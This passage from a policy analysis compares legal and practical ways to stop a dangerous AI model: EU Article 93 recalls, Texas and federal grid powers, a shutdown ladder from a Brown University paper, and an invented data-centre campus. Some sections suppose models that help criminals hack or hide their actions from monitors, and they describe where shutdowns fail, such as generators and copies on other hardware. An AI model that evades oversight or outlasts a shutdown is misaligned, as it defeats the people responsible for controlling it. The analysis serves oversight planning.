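The Act does not make the dialogue compulsory. It explicitly requires an evaluation before a request to reduce a model's risks, but not before a withdrawal. Without good evidence, though, the Commission would struggle to show that a withdrawal was necessary. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the decision. If the Commission announced its intention on Monday 1 March 2027, it would have to wait until 15 March. It can skip the wait if the matter is urgent, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the decision promptly.

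The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. The daily fine in the American AI Kill Switch Act would take thirty days to reach that sum. Article 93 does not give the Commission power to enter a data centre and switch the model off, so a developer could keep serving the model while it disputed the fine.

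### When the power took effect

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, so it could not have used Article 93 when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Until then, the Commission would find it hard to withdraw an older fallback model for a breach of those duties.

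In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. It did not change the 2026 start date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The proposal would also have generally made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own model. That could help in an emergency, because one office could decide whether to stop a faulty chatbot or the model beneath it. Stopping only the chatbot would let a hospital keep running a separate product that uses the same model.

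National authorities can already order the withdrawal or recall of particular AI systems that present a risk, and they have further powers under other laws. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The order had no exemption for essential users. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks, while users elsewhere kept the service.

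### Defence, national security and research

The AI Act has several exclusions, including one for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them. A missile-warning system built only for the French armed forces would be outside the Act, while a commercial chatbot that French officers shared with millions of civilians would still be subject to it.

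The exemption is less clear for a defence system built on a commercial model, because the military exclusion refers to systems and Article 93 applies to models. If the Commission recalled the model, the armed forces' system would still be lawful but might have no model to run on. A member state could keep its own copy on military servers and argue that national security remains its responsibility under the EU treaties. A member state that depended on the developer's servers would need the Commission to exempt military supply from the order.

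The Act also excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as most research and development before a model reaches the market. A university could therefore keep studying a model it had built solely for research, but a commercial model would not qualify just because the university's scientists used it, since its developer had not built it solely for that purpose.

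The exclusion for work before release also limits what the Commission can halt. Article 93 controls whether a model is available, so it is poorly suited to stopping a training run or dangerous use inside the developer's company. After a recall, the developer could presumably keep testing and repairing the model and, as under the AI Kill Switch Act, train a successor.

No exclusion covers hospitals, banks or power companies. They would have to rely on the words "necessary and appropriate" and on the general rule in EU law that official measures must be proportionate. These give the Commission a clearer reason than NC12 did to consider patients before it recalls a model, but they do not guarantee hospitals any extra time.

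### Europe's duties to keep services running

Two EU directives from 2022 deal with continuity. NIS2 covers cybersecurity for medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, which includes cloud providers and data centres. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers a wider range of dangers, such as floods and sabotage, and required governments to identify their critical organisations by 17 July 2026.

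NIS2 requires appropriate and proportionate measures, including backups, disaster recovery, crisis management and supplier security. Operators must prepare for interruptions, but the directive does not guarantee that none will happen. The Critical Entities Directive requires plans to resume essential services and find alternative suppliers, but it leaves most duties for digital infrastructure to NIS2. A data centre that a government named as critical would therefore mainly follow NIS2's cybersecurity rules.

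In an AI shutdown, these laws may help more by making customers prepare for the loss of a model. Large hospitals have to plan for losing important computer systems, which could include a frontier model. Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, gives banks a more specific duty to have exit strategies for technology services that support their critical functions. A bank that followed it should already know how to replace a fraud-detection model. The American shutdown bills place no such duty on a model's users.

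A hospital's plan for losing its usual model depends on having a replacement, and European hospitals may have slightly fewer frontier models to choose from. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Hospitals named as critical under the resilience directive have ten months after notification before its main duties apply, so some will not have finished their plans before mid-2027.

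### Which duty gives way

Neither NIS2 nor the AI Act contains a rule for a data centre that receives a shutdown order. In most cases the two laws would not conflict, because the Commission would order the provider to stop supplying the model, while the cloud company hosting the model would keep its machines secure and continue serving other customers. If one company was both developer and cloud provider, it would have to obey the order and keep the rest of its cloud running.

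Where a shutdown order under the AI Act conflicts with the continuity duty in NIS2, the duty should give way. It requires proportionate precautions, and a sensible regulator would not treat obeying a lawful order as a failure to take them. The AI Act also applies directly in every member state, so a national law based on NIS2 could not require a company to break it. NIS2 itself allows authorities to seek a temporary suspension of an essential company's authorisation for the services concerned if the company ignores orders to correct serious failings.

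The continuity duty would still limit how a company carries out a shutdown, even when the company has no choice about stopping. A cloud company that received a recall affecting one model could not use it as an excuse to neglect a hospital's backups, and it would have to plan the shutdown carefully enough to avoid damaging unaffected services.

NC12 would have caused a more direct conflict, because the same operator could have been an essential service under one part of the law and received a closure order under another. The specific order would almost certainly have prevailed. But the amendment did not protect the operator from claims by tenants whose contracts promised uninterrupted service. An operator worried about those claims might have hesitated, or cut off every tenant to avoid accusations of favouritism. A short clause protecting operators that carried out an order in good faith would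 have dealt with both problems.

### The two systems compared

| | Britain: NC12, as proposed | EU: Article 93, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of State, after making regulations | European Commission |
| What could stop | A data centre, or an AI system it runs | Supply of a general-purpose model in the EU |
| Operations outside the power | None listed | Defence-only systems; work solely for research |
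| Hearing before the order | None required | Normally at least ten working days |
| Who could go to court | The operator or provider, after enforcement action | The provider; others only if the order concerns them closely enough |
| Compensation | The High Court could order it | Only under general EU law, if the decision was unlawful |

The EU's power is more targeted. In the three-tenant data centre, a recall would stop the first company's model across the EU without affecting the scan-reading service or the patient records. Under NC12, those two tenants would have kept running only if the Secretary had chosen not to shut them down. The British proposal would have been more useful if the developer had lost control of its machines or refused to act, because only the operator could then stop them, and the EU's power does not extend to the operator.

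In both the EU and Britain, a hospital that used the dangerous model would have the best chance of keeping it if it persuaded officials to write an exemption before they issued the order. It could challenge an EU recall in the General Court only if the decision affected it directly and singled it out in some way, which is difficult for one customer among thousands to show. The recall would stay in force during the case unless the judges suspended it. In Britain, the hospital could seek judicial review of a direction, but it would first have to show why it had a better claim than the people the direction was meant to protect.

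## Cutting electricity to a data centre: who keeps power

If neither the developer nor the data-centre operator will stop a dangerous model, the government might try to cut off the electricity. Grid operators already disconnect customers when power runs short, and they have established ways of keeping hospitals supplied. Their rules are a useful precedent for exemptions. But cutting the supply is a poor way to stop AI, because many data centres can run on their own generators and the legal powers to disconnect customers exist to protect the grid.

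### How grid operators choose whom to cut off

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. If power stations can't keep up, the grid operator tells utilities to disconnect some customers so that the whole network doesn't fail. Engineers call this load shedding, because load is their word for demand on the grid.

In the United States, only a region's reliability coordinator, the organisation responsible for the region's whole grid, can declare an energy emergency. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01*, which concerned Texas in January 2026, sets out the three levels of the national standard. Before asking for the third level, an operator short of power must turn on every available power station and call on customers who have agreed to reduce their demand. At the third level, it can disconnect customers who have made no such agreement, which the industry calls firm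 load shed. The operator does not need a judge's approval, and there would be no time to get it.

The grid operator tells each utility how many megawatts to cut, usually in proportion to its customers' peak demand. The utility then opens switches at its substations. Each switch cuts off a feeder, a line that supplies a group of streets or a few large buildings. Ideally, the utility restores those feeders after an hour or so and cuts off others. Some feeders also have relays that disconnect them automatically if the grid's frequency falls too low.

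Utilities protect hospitals mainly by leaving their feeders out of rotating outages. Section 38.076 of the Texas Utilities Code requires utilities to file a load-shedding plan and lists of the customers or circuits they have designated as critical. Officials can use these lists at once. Section 39.918, which deals with serious power cuts, gives hospitals, police and fire stations, and water plants as examples of critical facilities. A utility can often protect only the whole feeder, so a laundry on the same feeder as a hospital keeps its power too. A hospital on an unprotected feeder has to rely on its own generators.

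Each protected feeder leaves fewer to share the cuts. Suppose a utility has to cut 20 per cent of its demand and protects feeders carrying 40 per cent. A third of the remaining demand must then be off at any time. If the utility protected 80 per cent, everyone else would lose power for the whole shortage. Something similar happened in Texas in February 2021, when the shortage was so large that some utilities could not rotate the cuts. Utilities also disconnected gas facilities that supplied power stations, partly because the facilities' owners had never applied for critical status.

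The drawback of an exemption from an AI order is different, because letting a hospital keep a model takes nothing from the model's other users but may leave more of the danger in place.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

A large AI data centre can use hundreds of megawatts, compared with perhaps ten for a suburban feeder. It usually connects directly to the high-voltage transmission network, so rotating outages among ordinary feeders don't reach it. Texas addressed this in Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025. Under the *Large Load Demand Management Service* section of the Texas Utilities Code, utilities must develop a protocol for reducing or cutting such customers' supply during firm load shed (emergency power cuts to protect the grid), and install any necessary equipment before the customer connects.

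Non-critical customers have to accept these cuts if they connect at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The act's better-known 75-megawatt threshold applies to other provisions. A 40-megawatt data centre that connected at transmission voltage in 2026 would therefore have to be ready for disconnection, while a 300-megawatt one that connected in 2024 would not have this duty.

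| Texas rule | Which sites it covers | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory load shedding | Non-critical sites connected at transmission voltage after 2025 | The utility can cut their supply during firm load shed |
| Voluntary programme | Sites using 75 megawatts or more | They reduce demand or switch to backup power when asked |
| Sharing an existing power plant's connection | New sites using 75 megawatts or more | They must be able to stop drawing grid power within 30 minutes, without compensation |

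Utility Dive describes the voluntary programme as a companion to the compulsory cuts. The act also exempts critical natural gas facilities and "critical load industrial customers" from those cuts, according to Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*. The gas facilities are presumably exempt because power stations need their gas. Texas utility rules reserve "critical load industrial" status for industrial sites where a power cut would create a danger on the premises.

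A data centre would have difficulty qualifying for either exemption. Cutting power to one that stored a hospital's records might endanger patients, but those patients would be miles from the data centre. Texas therefore protects a hospital's own electricity supply more clearly than the supply to the computers it depends on.

The grid operator needs to know little about those computers, as an earlier version of the bill shows. Under that version, a House committee text published by the Texas Legislature, a large customer could be told either to run its backup generators or to reduce its demand. Both would relieve the grid equally, but only reducing demand would stop any computing.

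### The Texas rules in 2026

In July 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas decided its first case about a data centre sharing an existing power plant's connection. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, planned a 260-megawatt AI site with Google beside a 265.5-megawatt wind farm, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). The commission had already approved another Crusoe data centre there, conditional on its being able to switch off within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, and it imposed the same condition on the second.

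Together, the two data centres had to be able to give up 525.5 megawatts, about twice what the wind farm could produce. The companies called this double-counting. The commission replied that if only one data centre switched off, the other would use the wind farm's output and the grid would gain no power.

Crusoe also warned that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and lose data. The commission considered this a commercial risk that Crusoe had accepted in return for a faster connection, but told the grid operator to give at least an hour's notice "when practicable". A developer ordered to halt a training run might make the same objection. Regular checkpoints would weaken it, and a regulator could allow time for an orderly stop.

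Other parts of the Texas system were still unsettled. In March, the commission voted to publish a draft rule on connecting new sites of 75 megawatts or more, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026). On 3 August, Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect, and the grid operator postponed the next stage of its study of those applications. White & Case says the audit only collects information and does not change the curtailment duties. The compulsory cuts apply only to sites connected after 2025, so they probably still covered a small share of the state's data centres.

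The 30-minute rule may also have the unintended effect of making data centres better able to keep running after they are disconnected from the grid. White & Case suggests that it could encourage developers to build long-lasting batteries or private power networks that operate separately from the grid. Crusoe's wider site already has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction.

### Federal orders to use backup generators

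Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary, in an emergency, order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of power. The Energy Department used this power in 39 events between 2000 and 1 October 2026, mostly storms, hurricanes or heat waves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026).

In January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright offered to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centres, factories and shops. Many of these sites have tens of diesel generators each, according to Mint's *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm*. The administration estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, as T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports.

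The orders generally let the grid operator require sites to run their generators, but only as a last resort, shortly before or during a level-three emergency. In Texas, the operator would contact each affected site directly, according to ERCOT's *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). It also had to tell the Energy Department within a day which generators it had used. When the emergency ended, sites could take the time they needed to ramp down their generators.

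The aim is to take large customers off the grid while their computers keep working. In May, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern states and Washington, D.C., asked for data centres to use their own generators instead of grid power. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) says this would help homes keep their supply. PJM could ask local utilities to help carry out the order. In a later heat wave, it told the department that this help might include disconnecting large customers from the grid "where lawful", according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026).

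In October, the Congressional Research Service still described the extent to which grid operators had used these powers as unclear. Seven operators received backup-generator orders during the winter, and the Department of Energy issued seven more orders over the summer. Bisnow's *US Lets Grids Tap Data Centers for Power* reports that data centres in Texas and the PJM region did not have to start their generators during the January storm. The American Public Power Association (2026) says that backup generation was used in Florida in February. On 2 July, conditions "nearly compelled" PJM to use it, according to the department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026).

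### Who is exempt from the federal orders

Each of these orders contains a class exemption. The January order to Texas excludes any generator "serving a critical reliability or backup need", including those at:

- hospitals and emergency call centres
- defence, homeland security and first-responder facilities
- air traffic control
- water and wastewater plants
- natural gas pipelines and gathering facilities
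- "other similar facilities"

The department repeated the list in its May and July orders to PJM. An October order had a similar exclusion, according to Infobae's *EEUU declaró la emergencia eléctrica en 13 estados y Washington D.C* (2026). The wording is quick to apply, and the last item allows for facilities the drafters forgot. For example, a dialysis clinic could reasonably claim to resemble a hospital.

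The exemption lets a hospital save its generators for its own use. It does not guarantee grid power, which depends on the utility's list of protected feeders.

A data centre that stores hospital records is a harder case. A generator that powers only those records might be serving a critical backup need, even though the building is not a hospital. If one group of generators supplies the whole building, including an AI developer, the grid operator would have to either exempt the developer's share too or call on generators that the hospital's records need. The orders do not resolve this, and officials could do so only if they knew which tenants each generator served.

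### Could these powers stop an AI system?

In Texas, the equipment could be useful for an emergency AI shutdown, because a new data centre will have a tested way for the utility to disconnect it. But Senate Bill 6 provides for disconnection only during firm load shed, when the grid is short of power. If the grid has plenty of power and a model is breaking into banks' computer systems, the bill gives the utility no authority to disconnect the data centre.

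Section 202(c) is worded more broadly. Its list of emergencies ends with "other causes", and the Congressional Research Service says the section gives the department discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. An official might argue that "delivery" includes withholding power from one customer.

A September 2026 ruling makes that argument much weaker. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down a Department of Energy (DOE) order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement. The court defined an emergency as "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular", according to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The department must also find that the responsible state has not acted and will not act in time. A model that helps criminals hack or hides its actions from monitors would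 not create an emergency under this test unless it also threatened the grid.

An AI system that was attacking a power company's control equipment might qualify, as might a training cluster whose demand swung sharply enough to threaten the grid's stability. In both cases the danger to the grid would justify the order. The order would have to address that danger and could not easily continue once the grid was safe.

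Section 215A of the Federal Power Act is a better fit for an AI attack on the grid. If the president declares a grid security emergency, for example because of a cyberattack, the Energy Secretary can order measures to protect critical electrical infrastructure. These orders can last up to fifteen days at a time. The section would not help if the AI attacked banks or hospitals but the grid was secure. The general emergency statutes give a president other arguments, but Congress did not write them to cut off a data centre's electricity either.

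States also have a strong claim to decide who gets power. On 9 October, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected a PJM plan that would have let large customers connect sooner if they agreed to have their power cut before grid emergencies. According to T&D World, the commission thought the plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and appear to discriminate against large customers. A federal order singling out one AI campus could face similar objections.

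If officials were willing to take the legal risk, an unlawful order might still cut the grid supply for days before a judge stopped it. Section 202(c) protects companies from liability for complying, even if a court later cancels the order, so a utility would have little reason to refuse. The Michigan order, issued in May 2025, had expired long before the court ruled.

The same commission decision allowed PJM to create a registry listing the locations and power supplies of sites that use at least 50 megawatts. In an AI emergency, the registry would help officials find a campus and estimate its demand. It would be more useful for deciding exemptions if it also recorded which tenants provided essential services.

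### The Brown University paper

In a paper that Brown University published in October 2026, Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could cut a dangerous AI system's electricity quickly and lawfully. In their six-step ladder, officials would turn to the grid only after earlier measures had failed.

| Step | Who acts | Main legal or practical difficulty |
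|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | Nobody may be watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily and cancel login credentials | Developer and cloud provider | They may lack a full list of accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies may run on hardware it doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator may refuse, and a court order takes time |
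| 5. Compel disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the building's operator | Many companies must act, under untested or unsuitable laws |
| 6. Disconnect the grid supply | Utility, grid operator and government | Backup power may keep the site running |

The paper is mainly about a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In its example, a mid-sized company licenses a model, modifies it and runs it on rented machines. The original developer has a contract with the company but cannot control the machines, so an order to the developer would not be enough.

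Cutting the electricity is therefore a weak last resort, because officials would have to resolve the legal uncertainties while the danger continued, and the site could keep running on its own power. The paper cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Data centres are designed to do this because their customers pay for service that survives a power cut.

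Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND seems to disagree. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, he says stopping AI in a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy", perhaps by pulling a plug. The two views are compatible if the person pulling the plug is inside and can also turn off the generators. A utility worker at an outside substation can't turn them off, and neither can an official who telephones the utility.

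Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic route if the companies won't act voluntarily. A judge could order the operator to switch off particular machines and could leave a hospital's servers out of the order. With prepared lawyers and a good case, the government might get a temporary order within hours. Without that preparation, it could take days just to establish which company controlled the machines.

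The paper accepts that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. Its warning matters most in serious but limited incidents, when a utility's lawyers would still ask what authority the government had. It also criticises current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The paper covers only US authority, so it does not discuss Britain's NC12, which would have required switching equipment and regular exercises.

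### A hypothetical 100-megawatt campus

The following example is invented. One operator runs a campus with three halls, and the figures include cooling:

- A training cluster uses 60 megawatts.
- A serving hall uses 35 megawatts. A developer runs two models there, a general chatbot and a model that reads medical scans for hospitals.
- A hospital group's records use 5 megawatts.

The chatbot has begun helping criminals break into computer networks. The government wants to stop it but has exempted the hospital records and the scan-reading model. The developer also runs the chatbot and the scan-reading model from another campus.

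Backup batteries last five minutes, long enough for the diesel generators to start. The generators can power the whole campus and share tanks holding 1.2 million litres. If each litre produces 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, the campus burns 25,000 litres an hour at full load, and the fuel lasts 48 hours without a delivery. Machines use no power once the operator switches them off, but if the developer only stops the chatbot, the freed machines take on other work and keep using power.

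| Order | What stops | Exempt work lost | Backup fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility cuts the feeders to the campus | Nothing for 48 hours, then all three halls | Records and this site's scan-reading, after 48 hours | In use; gone after 48 hours |
| Operator switches off the serving hall | Both models at this campus | This site's scan-reading, at once | Unused; would last about 74 hours if the grid failed |
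| Developer stops the chatbot | The chatbot at both campuses | None | Unused; would last 48 hours if the grid failed |

Cutting the feeders is the slowest and least selective of the three. The chatbot could help criminals for another two days on generator power, and the hospital records would then go offline with it. Officials could also make the operator turn off the generators, which would stop the chatbot within minutes, but the hospital would lose access to its records too unless it had a copy elsewhere.

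Fuel deliveries make the result less predictable. To continue at full load, the campus needs twenty 30,000-litre tankers a day. Police could block them, but this would also cut off fuel for the servers that hold hospital records. One tanker a day would be enough for those servers, so officials might let one in. But if the halls share fuel tanks, the operator could use that fuel to run the chatbot, and the exemption would work only if inspectors made sure that the other halls were off.

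The original fuel would keep the hospital records running for forty days if the operator switched off the other two halls. But an operator willing to do that could have switched off the serving hall on the first day, and nobody would have needed to cut the grid supply.

Ordering the operator to switch off that hall would stop the chatbot there much sooner. Hospitals could still read scans if the developer had enough spare chips at the other campus and moved that work there, but the chatbot would also keep running at that campus. The order should exempt any storage and security equipment that shares the hall's power supply. Under the assumptions above, training would continue in its own hall, because the danger came from a model already in service.

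An order to the developer would protect exempt work best, because it would stop the chatbot everywhere the developer ran it without affecting the scan-reading model. Only hospitals that used the chatbot itself would need a separate exemption or a fallback. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow such an order if the incident met one of its triggers. The order would fail if the developer refused to comply, or if another company were running the chatbot on machines the developer could not reach.

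In those cases, the hall order would be the better choice, and its success would depend on the campus's wiring. The hospital records system could stay on if it had separate switches, cooling, network connections and login servers. If its cooling pumps ran from the serving hall's electrical panel, its servers would overheat even though the order exempted them. An operator that found this in an exercise could move the pumps to another panel before an emergency.
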